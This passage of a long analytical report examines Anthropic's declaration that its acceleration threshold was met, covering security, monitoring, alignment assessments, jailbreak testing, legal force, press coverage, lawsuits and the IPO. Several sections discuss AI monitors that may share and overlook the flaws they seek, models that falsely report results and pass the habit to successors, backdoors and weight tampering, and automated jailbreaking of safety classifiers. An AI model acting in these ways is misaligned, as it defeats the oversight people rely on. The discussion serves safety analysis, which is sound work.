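Meeting the acceleration threshold did not in itself require Anthropic to stop or delay anything. The RSP lists five things Anthropic will do at that point: complete ambitious security research, keep and analyse full records of its AI development, assess its models' alignment, become better than outsiders at breaking its own safeguards, and publish Risk Reports on all of this. Anthropic had started on all five before November. According to a footnote, the list summarises commitments from elsewhere and creates no new ones.

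Anthropic's two promises to delay, which depend on its competitors, are unlikely to change that. Only the promise that applies when Anthropic is in the lead covers models it "will imminently develop", and it requires clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a comparable model. Amodei wrote in September that the whole industry was speeding up. Anthropic has not said that either promise applies.

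Most of the dates come from the Frontier Safety Roadmap, which Anthropic revised on 19 October, a week before it published its prospectus.

| Measure | Danger it addresses | Status in early December 2026 | Due before trading began on 19 November? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Experimental security research | Theft or alteration of models by the most capable attackers | Prototypes finished; wider use planned without a date | Yes, 30 September |
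| General security improvements | The same, through ordinary weak points | Planned for 1 July 2027 | No |
| "Eyes on everything" | Sabotage by staff, intruders or models | Planned for 1 January 2027 | No |
| Alignment assessments | Flaws that pass from one model to the next | In force, but Anthropic retired the related goal | Yes, 1 October |
| Internal attack testing | Misuse by people who get around the safeguards | Goal met on 6 October | No, finished early |
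| Next Risk Report | Risks that outsiders cannot see | Due by about mid-February 2027 | No |
| RSP change to keep people in charge | Research that nobody understands or controls | Under consideration, without a date | No |
| Embedded evaluators | Broken promises and blind spots | In force since autumn 2026 | No deadline |
| 14-day wait before a new model helps build the next | Flaws that pass from one model to the next | Announced on 30 November for future models | No |
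| Later start for the next model's pretraining | Too little time for safety work | Delay under way until January 2027 | No |

Anthropic set the roadmap dates before it declared the threshold met. It thought it plausible that AI could dramatically accelerate research "as soon as early 2027", and expected to have reached most of its goals by then. The November determination is about future models, so that schedule may still hold, with security as the main exception.

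### Theft and tampering

A thief who copies a model's weights can run it without the developer's safeguards. If the model also speeds up AI research, it can help the thief build the next one, which makes theft both more valuable and more dangerous. An intruder could also alter the weights without stealing them, so that the model secretly serves someone else.

Anthropic's *Previous goals*, an archive of targets the company has completed or changed, describes two research projects on these dangers. In one, Anthropic built prototype environments with extreme security and ran some of its ordinary work in them to see how much productivity it would lose. In the other, it built a system that checks whether an output came from a particular set of weights. If someone swapped in an altered model, its outputs would fail the check. Anthropic now signs all text passing to and from its models internally,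 which has caught one harmless glitch. The check would not reveal a flaw that Anthropic itself had trained into the genuine weights.

Anthropic considers both goals "broadly achieved", although it did little work on the physical security that was supposed to be part of the first. In May it doubted that isolated networks were feasible within one or two years, but by October it planned to run models in isolated environments "in the near future", which would be real progress.

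Most of the protection will have to come from more ordinary security work, because an attacker needs only one weak point. Anthropic has a list of improvements and aims to complete "a strong majority" of them by 1 July 2027, 233 days after the determination. At double the old pace, that period brings as much progress as about 15 months did before, so security may fall well behind the models it is meant to protect.

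Anthropic recommends that the industry adopt security against state-backed thieves, probably around the fourth of RAND's five levels. It does not promise to reach that level itself, but it will discuss in its Risk Reports whether it believes it has, so the next report should give readers some idea of how far it has to go.

### Sabotage from inside the company

In the second amendment, Anthropic warned that it "may lose visibility across certain processes" as Claude does more of the company's work. Zinner quotes the rest of the warning, that these processes might then be difficult for any person or group to understand and control.

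Anthropic's main response is its "eyes on everything" goal, which is to keep central records of all its critical AI development work and have AI search them for security threats and suspicious behaviour by employees or models. The search should also detect training that conflicts with Claude's constitution, the published document describing the character and values Anthropic wants Claude to have. Someone who plants a backdoor during training may leave only small traces, such as an unexplained change to a file on one system and an unusual login on another. Neither looks alarming alone, and without central records Anthropic might never connect them.

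The AI that reads the records is the weak point. If it is a version of Claude and shares the flaw it is looking for, it may overlook the evidence or explain it away. People cannot review the records unaided when the average engineer reportedly produces 45 times as much code as in 2024. Anthropic could test the AI by planting violations in the records, ideally chosen by outsiders, and counting how many it finds.

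The target date is 1 January 2027, 43 days after trading began. The roadmap entry is headed "Moving toward" such a state, a lower bar than the RSP's "achieve", so Anthropic could meet the roadmap goal in January and still have gaps.

### Flaws that pass from one model to the next

If a model has a slight tendency to report that an experiment worked when it didn't, it may reward the same habit when it grades training examples for its successor. The successor could then be a little more lenient when it grades examples for the next model, and no single step needs to look like sabotage.

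Alignment assessments are supposed to catch this before it spreads. Anthropic tests each model's behaviour and uses interpretability, the study of the computations inside a model, to look for problems that behaviour alone does not reveal. It also tests whether its methods can catch deliberately misaligned models, though it did less of this than it intended.

On 19 October, 18 days after the target date, Anthropic retired the roadmap goal that covered this work. It had done much of what it planned, but it had stopped routinely comparing a sample of its training data with the constitution because the comparison found nothing that existing reviews missed. A recent repeat found nothing either.

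Dropping a redundant test is reasonable, but this null result is weaker evidence than it appears because the goal covered only inconsistencies "that Claude itself can detect". A model that shares a flaw may fail to detect the data that would pass the flaw on. Searching training data for conflicts with the constitution is still part of "eyes on everything" in the RSP, so the check may return in another form. For now, Anthropic has no alignment goal with a deadline, just as it expects its models to do much more of the work on their successors.

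Under the retired goal, the Responsible Scaling Officer could allow staff to use a new internal model before its alignment audit was complete, and "usually will". The waiting period that Amodei announced on 30 November narrows this gap between first use and completed audit. In the pledge, which Häggström quotes, Anthropic says it will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research "aimed at improving the capabilities of future AI models".

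Two weeks is enough for a first round of tests, but not to find flaws that appear only after months of use. Under the pledge, a new model could start on safety research immediately, although a flaw there could be at least as harmful as in other work. The pledge also doesn't make clear whether staff may use an unfinished version during training, and it leaves Anthropic to decide which models advance the frontier. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, notes that Amodei proposes that the law require a wait of 60 to 90 days.

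Parekh also reports that Anthropic is delaying the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The delay gives the safety teams more time, but it also gives researchers more time to look for better training methods, and Anthropic can use any they find by January in the delayed model. The delay could therefore set Anthropic's progress back by less than six weeks.

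Anthropic's August decision not to release Model 2 protects the public from misuse of that model, but does not stop staff from using it to build the next one.

### Attacks on the safeguards

A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to do something its safeguards should prevent. Anthropic pays outsiders to find jailbreaks through bug bounties, and it aimed to build an internal system that finds more serious ones than all the participants combined.

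Anthropic's automated system and human bounty participants both tested the classifiers that block requests for help with biological weapons. The bounties ran from 20 April to 11 September and used eight questions against three generations of classifier, making 24 combinations. The automated system beat the best human submission in 23 of them and matched it in the other. It took one to two days, while the bounties took weeks to months.

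This is the clearest success on the list, and Anthropic achieved it almost three months early. But the test was narrow. It provides little evidence about jailbreaks in other fields, such as hacking, and none about whether a model would misbehave unprovoked. Anthropic also judged the result itself and, as of October, had not published a detailed account.

### Which decisions would people have to approve?

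On 2 November, Anthropic mentioned a change to its RSP intended to keep frontier development under human direction. Of the measures, this one most directly addresses the fear of recursive self-improvement, but it is also the least developed. The passage that IT之家 translated gives the aim but no mechanism.

An obvious mechanism would be to require human approval for certain research decisions. The Responsible Scaling Officer already approves relevant decisions to develop or deploy models, and the chief executive and that officer approve each Risk Report. But thousands of smaller decisions fall between these, such as which behaviour to reward in training or which data to leave out, and Claude increasingly makes or shapes them.

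Requiring a person to sign off on every change that AI agents propose would achieve little. If agents propose 200 changes a day and one person spends eight hours reviewing them, each change gets less than two and a half minutes. A workable rule would require human approval only for decisions that are hard to reverse, such as starting a large training run or letting a new model change how its successor is trained. It would also have to specify what the approver needs to understand, because someone who approves a training run based on Claude's own summary has only nominal control over the decision.

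Anthropic has a commercial reason to keep the list of decisions that require approval short, since every approval slows research that its competitors may be automating. The length of the list will therefore show how serious Anthropic is about the change.

### Evaluators inside the company

Embedded evaluators come from Amodei's September essay, not from the threshold, but they are the outsiders best placed to see whether Anthropic keeps its other promises. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), employee-like access should let evaluators watch a model develop during training, follow the decisions about it and talk directly to staff. Accenture, a consulting firm, will test models and safeguards through its AI business, Faculty.

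METR's team started in October. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced the team's access on 15 October, along with work by the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and early talks with Hugging Face. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), six METR employees work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment, and Anthropic keeps the right to require redactions.

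This measure was in force before the share sale. But Anthropic announced METR's new access only two weeks before METR finished collecting evidence for its November study, so the study shows little about what embedded evaluators can achieve.

Funding is an unsolved problem. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic pays Accenture and said in the same announcement that pooled or government funding would be better. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of evaluation over five years. Accenture is too large to depend on Anthropic, but with that much at stake in a new line of business, it has a reason not to embarrass its first big client. METR is the more credible critic because it takes no payment.

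There are no standards yet for what embedded evaluators may see or how they should report it. Anthropic has promised a policy proposal on the evaluators' access, funding and independence by 15 December.

### Do the commitments bind Anthropic?

As written, all of these measures are voluntary and revocable. Anthropic calls the RSP "our voluntary framework", and its board can change the policy after consulting the Trust, which is how the company dropped its original commitment to pause. The roadmap is even less binding. In the roadmap's first eight months, Anthropic met one goal early, moved a security deadline from May to September and retired the alignment goal. It published a reason each time, and the reasons are mostly sensible, but nobody outside the company could have blocked the changes.

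Federal law adds little because, as Chan and Huamani report, the Trump administration has encouraged AI companies to police themselves. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, adds more. It requires large frontier developers to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The framework must cover the security of unreleased weights, the use of outside assessors, and risks from models that the developer uses only internally. Developers must also send the state regular summaries of their assessments of those internal risks, and they may not make materially false or misleading statements about how they manage catastrophic risk. The law also protects employees who report serious dangers.

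California's SB 53 makes some of Anthropic's promises legally binding, but possibly not the ones in the roadmap. Anthropic writes in the RSP that it handles laws such as SB 53 in "separate compliance frameworks". If "eyes on everything" slips to March, whether Anthropic has broken California law depends on what its SB 53 framework says. Anthropic can also amend that framework, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. SB 53 does not prescribe a level of security, a waiting period or a pause.

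Only California's attorney general can enforce these rules, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue averaged about $1 million every eight minutes, so the publicity and the investigation would probably hurt the company more than the fine.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, so it did not apply when Anthropic sold its shares. It also requires a published safety framework, and it sets a 72-hour deadline for reporting critical safety incidents, compared with 15 days in California. Fines reach $1 million for a first violation. Neither law makes a faster pace of research a reportable incident, so Anthropic could double its speed again without having to report that alone to either state.

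Under securities law, shareholders could sue if the registration statement described a safeguard that did not exist or a plan that Anthropic did not intend to carry out. As a listed company, Anthropic also has to avoid misleading investors in its later reports. But a company that sincerely plans something, then changes its mind and discloses the change, has usually not misled anyone. A member of the public who is worried about Claude has no securities claim.

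Because Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, its shareholders can also sue to enforce the directors' duty to balance profit against the public benefit. Under Delaware law, they must hold at least 2% of a listed company's shares, or $2 million worth if that is less, which is a small stake in a company of Anthropic's size. Winning would be much harder, and a court is unlikely to tell directors when to train a model, because the law protects directors who make an informed and disinterested decision that a person of sound judgement could approve.

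Ordinary liability for harm also remains. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees with Amodei that new AI laws should not weaken this liability and that liability alone is not enough. It makes companies pay after the harm is done, which is little use against a disaster too large for anyone to pay for.

Outside reviewers can check much of what the law does not cover. With access to internal records, an evaluator can easily verify the 14-day wait by comparing the date training ended with the date the model was first used in capability research. Evaluators can also see whether central records exist and which teams are missing from them. Under the RSP, an external reviewer of a Risk Report receives a nearly unredacted copy and must publicly judge whether the reasoning is sound and the redactions are fair. About once a year, another outside party checks whether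 Anthropic followed its procedures.

Anthropic's November declaration that the threshold had been met did not by itself trigger mandatory external review, the safeguard most directly tied to it. Review is required only when a significantly redacted report covers a model that Anthropic has concluded crosses the threshold. Anthropic based the declaration on models it expects, and it has not publicly named any model that crosses the threshold. If that is still so in February, it could publish the next Risk Report without the full review and still comply with its policy. This seems unlikely, because METR has already reviewed several of these reports and the Trust can demand a review.

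Reviewers also cannot force Anthropic to act. When Anthropic dropped the planned check of how it divides computing power between capabilities and safety, METR had to accept the decision. If an evaluator finds in January that the monitoring covers half of what it should, the evaluator can say so, within the limits on confidential information, but Anthropic can continue without fixing the gap.

The law therefore requires Anthropic to be honest about its safeguards and to follow the framework it files for California. No outsider can make it meet the January or July deadlines, keep the 14-day wait or reach a given level of security, and no one can make it adopt the rule on human direction. Amodei writes that Anthropic hopes to "formalize over time" the steps it announced in November. Until it does, or a legislature acts, those steps depend on the continued support of the company's leaders.

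## How the press reported the disclosures

Anthropic published its warning about recursive self-improvement in documents written for investors, so most other people learned of it from journalists, if at all. Reporters relied on the same few sentences but gave quite different accounts of what had happened.

### What each report said had happened

TechCrunch reported the new passage on 2 November, the day Anthropic filed it. Hunt rewrote the story that evening and got most of the facts right, including that Anthropic had not designated any current model as past the threshold. The weak point is the label "RSI threshold", because Hunt defines recursive self-improvement as "a point where AI could begin accelerating its own development". Claude had already been speeding up Anthropic's research for months, so by that definition the warning came too late. Hunt also writes that Anthropic "told TechCrunch"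 things that appear in the filing. This is a small mistake, but it matters because investors can sue under Section 11 over a registration statement and not over a remark to a reporter.

On 3 November IT之家 wrote that Anthropic seemed to warn in the filing that it would soon develop a model capable of recursive self-improvement. Anthropic had forecast a pace of progress, not a model with a particular ability. The Chinese translation also made the wording stronger. "Dramatically accelerated progress" became "explosive technological progress" (爆发式技术进展), and the "threshold" became a "red line" (红线), which suggests a limit nobody should cross. The RSP does not forbid Anthropic from crossing the threshold. A Chinese reader who heard a week later that the company had crossed its red line could reasonably have concluded that it had broken its own rules.

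The Argentine site Cultura Geek made a different mistake the same day. *Anthropic advierte que podría estar cerca de que la IA se mejore* (Samaniego, 2026) has a headline saying that AI may soon improve itself on its own ("sola"). The sentence beneath it fairly summarizes the filing, describing an AI that speeds up the development of the next one. But the headline describes autonomy, which Anthropic said in the same filing it did not expect to be able to use safely.

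Journalists had been confusing these two stages since June. Axios opened its report on *When AI builds itself* by saying Anthropic believed AI would "soon" be able to advance itself "without human involvement". Anthropic had written "We are not there yet" and called recursive self-improvement "not inevitable", though it said this could come sooner than most institutions were prepared for. *RSI Is the New AGI*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, says the term "erupted" on social media after an essay that mostly tracked the productivity of Anthropic's software engineers. By November, "recursive self-improvement" was the obvious label for any news about Claude and AI research, and Anthropic used it in the filing too.

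The Associated Press did better in its 5 November report on METR's estimate. Chan and Huamani open too broadly by saying that Anthropic is developing its AI systems about twice as fast as a year earlier, when METR's estimate covers only well-specified tasks. But they give that limit a few paragraphs later, along with METR's other main caveats. They also quote METR's understanding that AI could not yet make "highly significant and fully autonomous contributions" to the most important parts of training, a point that several headlines that week got wrong.

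Chan and Huamani reported that the pace had roughly doubled, but they did not mention that Anthropic had a formal test for exactly this, the acceleration threshold, or that it had issued a warning about the threshold three days before. The TechCrunch story covered the threshold but gave no outside estimate of how close it was.

The second amendment got less attention at first. In mid-November Gizmodo wrote that Anthropic had disclosed its determination "quietly". That is fair, since Zinner found no announcement outside the filing, but Anthropic did not hide the news, because anyone could read the filing on the SEC's website.

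The Financial Times followed on 18 November with *Anthropic's AI advances trigger new safety fears on eve of IPO*. According to Techkoll, the newspaper reported that Anthropic had activated part of the RSP, a framework meant to stop AI from developing so fast that it causes "catastrophic risks". Anthropic had started on all five measures tied to the threshold before November, so "activated" misleadingly suggests that the safeguards had been idle. The description of the framework is also misleading, because the RSP does not generally limit how fast Anthropic develops AI.

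Techkoll also cites CASRAI, a research administration organisation, which summarised the change as a move from "may imminently meet" to "has met". That summary is accurate but leaves out the most important qualification, that Anthropic based the finding on models it expected to build.

### Danger, formality, forecast or sales pitch

Most of the coverage of the filings, including the October version, fits one of four framings. Each has some support in the documents.

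| Framing | Example | What supports it | What it leaves out |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A warning of danger | Mills, whose article shows the earth as a bomb with Claude's logo on the fuse | Anthropic wrote that capabilities could outpace its safeguards | METR judged the catastrophic risk from the July models to be low |
| A legal formality | Nolan, where existential risk appears "alongside the usual warnings" | Every S-1 must list risk factors | Anthropic rewrote the threshold passage twice in 15 days |
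| A change of forecast | Zinner, who sets the three versions side by side | "May" became "have", and the stated basis is expected models | Anthropic has not said whether its forecast changed or only its decision |
| A sales pitch | The sceptics in IT之家, who suspect promotional talk | Anthropic presents faster research as a competitive advantage | Its public August report understated the speed-up |

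Calling the passage a formality explains why it was included, but not its content. Companies copy standard warnings from one filing to the next, so a standard warning would not have needed rewriting. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* quotes an expert who called the threat from AI "not an ordinary technology risk".

Zinner's framing fits the November documents best. It also explains how Anthropic could declare the threshold met a day after writing that Mythos 5.2 did not meet it. This apparent contradiction could easily have led to more bad headlines.

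### The case that the warnings were marketing

By the time of the filings, commentators already suspected Anthropic of using danger to sell itself. The company had published *When AI builds itself* three days after submitting its draft S-1. Constellation Research's *My internal monologue reading Anthropic's big idea posts* called the essay potentially scary "because it's also great marketing". The Miami Herald wrote that "the safety message and the growth machine run on the same calendar". Stan (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic warn of AI risks while racing to IPO*, noted that within two weeks both OpenAI and Anthropic had published warnings, released their most powerful models yet, offered developers free tools and filed confidentially to go public.

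Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's warning over AI self-improvement has a hidden message*, from 9 June, makes the charge in the most detail. Every figure in Anthropic's essay came from inside the company and was unaudited. The essay also did not separate progress due to AI from progress due to computing power, data and human-led research. Anthropic offered to pause only if its rivals verifiably did the same, so it would not have to pause if they never agreed. Giansiracusa, the mathematician who had doubted that AI-written code amounted to a great leap, said of the offer, "I don't think it's a genuine call to slow down."

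Tom's Hardware adds that Anthropic had done something similar in April, when it announced that Mythos Preview had found thousands of severe security vulnerabilities. Critics later questioned how much of that claim rested on a small sample checked by hand. The article also describes Anthropic as a front-runner lobbying for limits that it would help set.

Seeming dangerous can be good for an AI company because evidence of danger is often also evidence of ability. Drew begins *Anthropic Sounds Alarm on Recursive Self-Improvement*, in The Information, by writing that Anthropic "boasted" about how much of its code Claude writes, and both "alarm" and "boasted" fit. In March the Chinese developer MiniMax had marketed its M2.7 model as "self-evolving", according to Tom's Hardware, so at least one company thought self-improvement would attract customers. It should appeal even more to investors, since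 a company whose models speed up its own research may have a lead that keeps growing.

By November, critics could point to the prospectus, where Anthropic described "closing the loop" as a basis for staying competitive. Techkoll reports that Max Tegmark, who chairs the campaign group Future of Life Institute, accused Anthropic's leaders of warning the public about uncontrollable systems while telling investors that self-improvement was their advantage. Tom's Hardware had suspected Anthropic of hype in June, whereas Tegmark thinks the danger is real and that Anthropic is making it worse. The prospectus supports Tegmark's description of the pitch fairly well, but it does little to show that Anthropic exaggerated.

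### The replies

The timing is weaker evidence of motive than it looks. Clark had given Axios much the same forecast on 7 May, more than three weeks before Anthropic submitted the draft, and the acceleration threshold dates from 2024. But a company of this size prepares for a share sale over many months, so the May interview does not remove the suspicion. InvestmentNews' *Why would an AI company headed for an IPO* (2026) drew attention to the same timing because it seemed odd that a company about to sell shares would ask whether its industry ought to stop. Since the dates can make the warning look either too convenient for the company or contrary to its interests, they reveal little about the motive.

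Defenders can also point to the law. In September The State of AI, a news site, described the dilemma facing Anthropic's lawyers. If the company described the danger as its own staff do, it would give "every plaintiff's lawyer, short seller and hostile senator" a damaging admission. If it played the danger down, its alignment science lead, Hubinger, would be on record contradicting the filing, which might be worse. Anthropic therefore had a strong reason to disclose what it believed, whether or not the disclosure impressed anyone.

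Anthropic is unlikely to have invented the acceleration, because it would be liable for false statements in its filings, but the claim could be true and still serve as marketing. Liability also gives little reason to trust the June essay, which was not part of any registration statement.

METR's estimate is a better answer to Tom's Hardware. In June it was fair to object that nobody outside Anthropic had examined the numbers, but by November METR had examined the company's internal data and made its own estimate of the speed-up. Its guess about AI's share also addresses the missing breakdown, but less firmly, because outsiders cannot see most of the evidence for it. METR largely agrees with the warnings, which makes them harder to dismiss as hype.

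The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, argued in June that Anthropic was "absolutely right to issue a warning" but had understated the risks. This argument is about the essay's content, so it would hold even if Anthropic had published the essay purely to attract investors.

The August Risk Report is the most useful evidence of Anthropic's motive. Anthropic left its central estimate of acceleration, just below two, out of the public version, which METR thought "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". A company trying to impress investors with its acceleration would surely have published that number, especially three months before a share sale. Anthropic may have had other reasons to be vague, such as withholding information from rivals or avoiding pressure to declare the threshold met, but those reasons would have had to outweigh any wish to advertise.

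Anthropic's silence after 10 November is weaker evidence that the determination was not meant to sell shares. US law restricts how a company may promote its shares during an offering, so lawyers would probably have advised silence whatever the motive. Even without publicity, the filing also reached the people deciding whether to buy.

Warnings can also cost a company money, because cautious customers may hesitate and politicians may quote the filing when they propose new rules. These costs are hard to measure, and Anthropic may have thought the publicity was worth more. The pause that Anthropic announced on 30 November is more convincing. Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that the company stopped general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up. Holding back a model is a real sacrifice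 for a company that depends on having the best one. However, Anthropic announced the pause eleven days after its shares began trading, so it cannot show what the company would have been willing to risk before the sale.

### What would tell a warning from a sales pitch

The most useful evidence of whether Anthropic is sincere comes from cases where an honest company would act differently from one making a sales pitch. More warnings would not settle the question, because a sincere company and a cynical one would both issue them. A rise in the share price would not settle it either, since investors can be impressed by something Anthropic said for other reasons.

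One test would be how Anthropic responds to a disappointing measurement. Suppose METR repeats its study in 2027 and finds that progress has fallen back to 1.3 times the old pace. If Anthropic wants to inform people, it should report this as plainly as it reported the determination and explain what went wrong with its forecast. If acceleration is mainly a selling point, it has an incentive to change the subject or choose a more flattering measure.

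The pause on new releases is another test. Anthropic gives up little by pausing while Claude compares well with its rivals, but it will give up a lot if OpenAI or Google releases something clearly better. If it continues the pause for several months after that, critics will find it hard to argue that it sacrifices nothing by issuing its warnings. Their case will be much stronger if it ends the pause within days of a rival's launch without showing that its safeguards have improved.

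The SEC's comment letters may show whether its staff asked for the passage added in November. If they did, Anthropic probably did not add it as promotion. Earlier drafts and internal messages would reveal more, because they could show whether researchers, lawyers or marketing staff wanted the changes, but outsiders are unlikely to see them unless someone sues.

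## From the share sale to early December 2026: reactions and next steps

Two days after Anthropic told investors that it had met the acceleration threshold, four nonprofits asked a California court to stop the company and its main rivals from developing more advanced AI. A public campaign against Anthropic began on 18 November, the day before its shares started trading. By early December, Anthropic and OpenAI were arguing in public about how to measure a limit on AI capabilities.

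### A lawsuit that quotes the defendants

On 12 November in San Francisco, Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business. The groups want a judge to bar the companies from developing or deploying new models, according to *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (Swenson, 2026).

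The suit relies on California's Unfair Competition Law, which lets private parties seek court orders against unlawful or unfair business practices. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) lists five practices that the plaintiffs call unlawful, starting with recursive self-improvement. No California statute forbids using AI to improve AI, so the case depends heavily on the plaintiffs' further argument that the companies are creating a public nuisance by endangering health and interfering with other people's property. That argument fits AI agents breaking into outside computer systems fairly well, but it is harder to make about research inside a company, where most of the feared harm has not happened yet.

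The plaintiffs take much of their evidence from the defendants' own statements. Irreplaceable Education Fund et al.'s *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) quotes Elon Musk comparing AI development to "summoning the demon" and Amodei putting the chance that things go "really, really badly" at about 25%. It also quotes Anthropic's second amendment, filed two days earlier, on harm so large that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover it. The plaintiffs accept the companies' warnings about catastrophic risk, writing, "Unfortunately, Defendants are not wrong."

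This is awkward for the companies, which would have to contradict their own leaders to deny the danger. But a warning that something could happen does not prove it is likely enough to justify a court order. Amodei's 25% is an opinion about the future of AI in general, including what other companies and malicious users do. Sam Altman's remark that AI would "probably most likely lead to the end of the world" dates from 2015.

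The plaintiffs also write that the companies say they are rapidly approaching the moment when AI begins improving itself "without human intervention". Anthropic's determination was about acceleration rather than autonomy, so it would support a narrower claim, that Anthropic formally expects AI to double the pace of progress and has warned that its safeguards may not keep up.

Someone with no connection to the companies can sue under this law only if they have lost money or property. The plaintiffs say they had to divert resources from other work, a kind of loss that the California Supreme Court accepted in a 2023 case against the insurer Aetna. Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026) reports that Meta declined to comment on the suit and the other companies did not immediately respond. A court seems unlikely to order five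 companies to stop research. But if the case survives the companies' early objections, the plaintiffs could demand internal documents, perhaps including evidence that Anthropic redacted from METR's report.

In their October suits against OpenAI, eight states make the more limited request that it be barred from developing self-improving models unless it can ensure that those models are aligned with human values. Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'* describes a separate case in which AI users accuse Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceX and Google of illegally agreeing to slow down. Anthropic is also being sued for developing AI too fast.

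### The MisAnthropic Statement

The campaign of 18 November centred on *The MisAnthropic Statement*, a short text organised by the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit. The signatories write that Anthropic warns recursively self-improving AI could escape human control, "yet races to build it first". They accuse the company of using its reputation for safety to court investors and staff while weakening its safety pledges and lobbying for rules that serve its interests.

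About 430 people had signed by the following evening, according to *Pünktlich zum Börsenstart* ("Just in time for the stock market debut"; Frank, 2026). They include the Nobel laureates Oliver Hart and Sheldon Glashow, the computer scientist Judea Pearl, three Fields medallists and the law professors Lawrence Lessig and Laurence Tribe. Giansiracusa, the mathematician who had doubted Anthropic's June essay, signed too. So did people connected with the lawsuit, such as Phil Aroneanu of Irreplaceable and Sarah Gardner, a co-founder of Heat Initiative.

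Constantin (2026), in *‘Not a safe AI company’*, points out that the signatories rarely agree about AI. Nate Soares runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants the race to superintelligence stopped, while Guillaume Verdon founded a movement that wants AI built as fast as possible. This disagreement probably explains why the statement urges people to "reject" Anthropic's attempt to amass power but does not ask the company to slow down. Verdon would presumably not have signed it if it had.

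The Future of Life Institute, whose founders Max Tegmark and Anthony Aguirre both signed, went further in *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026). Aguirre wants Anthropic to stop pursuing recursive self-improvement immediately and to push for binding laws that make its competitors stop too. Tegmark calls Anthropic "the most guilty" of the AI companies and asks investors whether the return is worth risking the lives of their families. The institute timed its statement to the share sale, but its position was older. On 28 September, *We must pressure AI companies* (Brakel, 2026) had called for immediate limits on recursive self-improvement across the industry.

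Some of the institute's evidence only weakly supports its conclusion. Tegmark says Anthropic warns in public and races "in private", but the company described faster research as a competitive advantage in a public prospectus, alongside the warnings. The institute also cites a leaked 2023 pitch to investors for a "next-gen algorithm for AI self-teaching". TechCrunch, which reported the leak, took that phrase to refer to constitutional AI. In that training method, a model criticises its own answers against written principles but does not design its successor.

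The institute understates its case in one place by quoting Anthropic's warning that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Eight days earlier, Anthropic had replaced those words with a finding that the threshold had been met.

The signatories are right that Anthropic weakened its pledges, but it didn't make the biggest change "quietly": the company announced it in February and explained it at length. The evidence for the lobbying charge is mixed. The institute says Anthropic withheld support from a 2024 California safety bill until legislators removed important provisions. After those amendments, Amodei wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, and the following year the company endorsed SB 53. Critics also say Anthropic's more recent draft federal bill would weaken state laws.

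The hardest problem for the coalition is that Anthropic's rivals would probably continue if Anthropic alone did as its critics ask. The joint statement does not explain why that would be safer, but Aguirre's demand for a law that binds everyone addresses the problem. Amodei partly agreed twelve days later, when he called for legal speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, but he still rejected a stop. He and Aguirre differ mainly on whether Anthropic should stop before such a law exists.

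### The share sale

Anthropic raised $81.3 billion, more than the $75 billion SpaceX raised in June, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). The offering consisted of 980 million shares, according to the Associated Press's *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). Revell's *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO* (2026) reports that demand was strong and that the company set aside up to 20% of the shares for individual investors. The Irish Times' *Anthropic shares jump 17% after record Wall Street listing* (2026) reports that Anthropic had enlarged the offering.

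| Time | Share price | Compared with the offer price |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Offer | $83 | |
| First trade, 19 November | $111.50 | 34% higher |
| Close, 19 November | $97.17 | 17% higher |
| Within a week | Below $83 | Lower |
| 4 December | About $120 | About 45% higher |

*Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company was briefly worth more than $2 trillion at the first trade. Most of the fall from that price took about half an hour, according to *Anthropic Shares Close 17% Above IPO Price After Early Retreat* (EconoTimes, 2026), and anyone who bought at the opening price had lost 13% by the close. The Nasdaq Composite fell 2.3% that day, and US indexes hit seven-month lows, according to *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (Stan, 2026). The later prices come from two December articles in Fortune, one of them *Is Anthropic's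 IPO a boom or a bust?* (Terrats, 2026).

None of this shows that investors factored the threshold into Anthropic's share price. The usual test is to compare the share price just before and after the news, but Anthropic had no public share price on 2 or 10 November. Its first public price already reflected investors' views of both amendments. Amazon and Google, which own stakes in Anthropic, were trading on those days, but the stakes are too small a part of either company's value for their share prices to be very informative.

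The 17% rise does not help either. It measures how far the offer price was below what the market would pay. It is also close to the average first-day gain for US offerings since 1980, which finance professor Jay Ritter puts at a little under 20%.

Even if the share price reacted to this finding alone, the reaction would be hard to interpret, because investors would have reasons to pay more and reasons to pay less. Faster research could give Anthropic a growing lead over its rivals, or it could lead to new restrictions and lower prices for AI. If these effects cancelled out, the share price would not move, however seriously investors took the news.

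Share prices are an especially poor guide to the worst outcomes, because an investor who expects everyone to die gains little by selling. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish argued in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and real interest rates* (2023) that interest rates are a better guide. People have less reason to save if they expect enormous wealth or extinction soon, and less saving should push rates up.

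At most, the sale shows that the warnings did not put off enough buyers to spoil it. It also did little to ease the financial constraints on slowing down. The $81.3 billion is about 9% of the $895.4 billion in purchase commitments and leases that Anthropic disclosed on 2 November.

### A low-risk model and a threshold already met

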